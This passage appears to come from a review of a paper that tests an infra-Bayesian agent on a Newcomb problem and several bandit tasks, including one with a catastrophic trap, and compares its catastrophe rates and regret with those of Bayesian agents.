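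The Newcomb experiment uses smaller prizes, with 1 in the transparent box and 10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the predictor's accuracy is α, taking one box is worth 10α on average and taking both is worth 11 − 10α. The two averages are equal when α = 0.55. Over 1,000 simulated episodes at each accuracy, the agent took one box above this threshold and both below it. With the original prizes, the threshold would be 0.5005.

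This confirms that the program calculates correctly, but it doesn't settle the dispute about the columns. The programmers gave the agent the full reward table, the predictor's accuracy and the fact that the prediction depends on its policy, so it had nothing to learn. An ordinary Bayesian program with the same policy-dependent model would make the same choices.

The other experiments use bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 or 0. When the infra-Bayesian agent's beliefs contained only one a-measure, its results matched those of a Bayesian agent exactly, as expected. In a second test, the probability of a reward could change every turn, anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per turn. Its expected reward can be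 at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per turn lower than that of an agent that knows the true probabilities. For an agent that always chooses arm 1, the gap can reach 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

The Bayesian agents in that test were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, so they are a weak baseline. The paper acknowledges that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

The most informative experiment includes a trap. One arm pays with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm sometimes costs 1,000. The Bayesian agents have a prior probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent treats this as Knightian uncertainty. The table gives the results for agents that always choose the arm they currently value most:

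| share of worlds that are risky | agent | catastrophe rate | median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **99%** | infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| **99%** | Bayesian, prior 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| **99%** | Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| **1%** | infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| **1%** | Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, and exactly as well as one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's because it was cautious. The pattern was the same for Bayesian agents that explored by Thompson sampling, meaning that they acted on a hypothesis drawn at random according to its current probability. With the wrong prior in mostly risky worlds, their catastrophe rate was 0.645.

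All of these problems have a few possible outcomes, and no state carries over between turns. The program handles only small sets of hypotheses and has not yet been extended to multi-step decisions, continuous states or neural networks.

The paper also reports that the agent's regret grows linearly, so its average loss per turn doesn't shrink with experience. This is consistent with the theory's learning guarantees, because the paper compares the agent with one that knows the true environment, while Kosoy's definition compares it with the best result that a hypothesis can guarantee. By her definition, the agent that always chose arm 2 had no regret, since no policy could guarantee more than 0.4 per turn.
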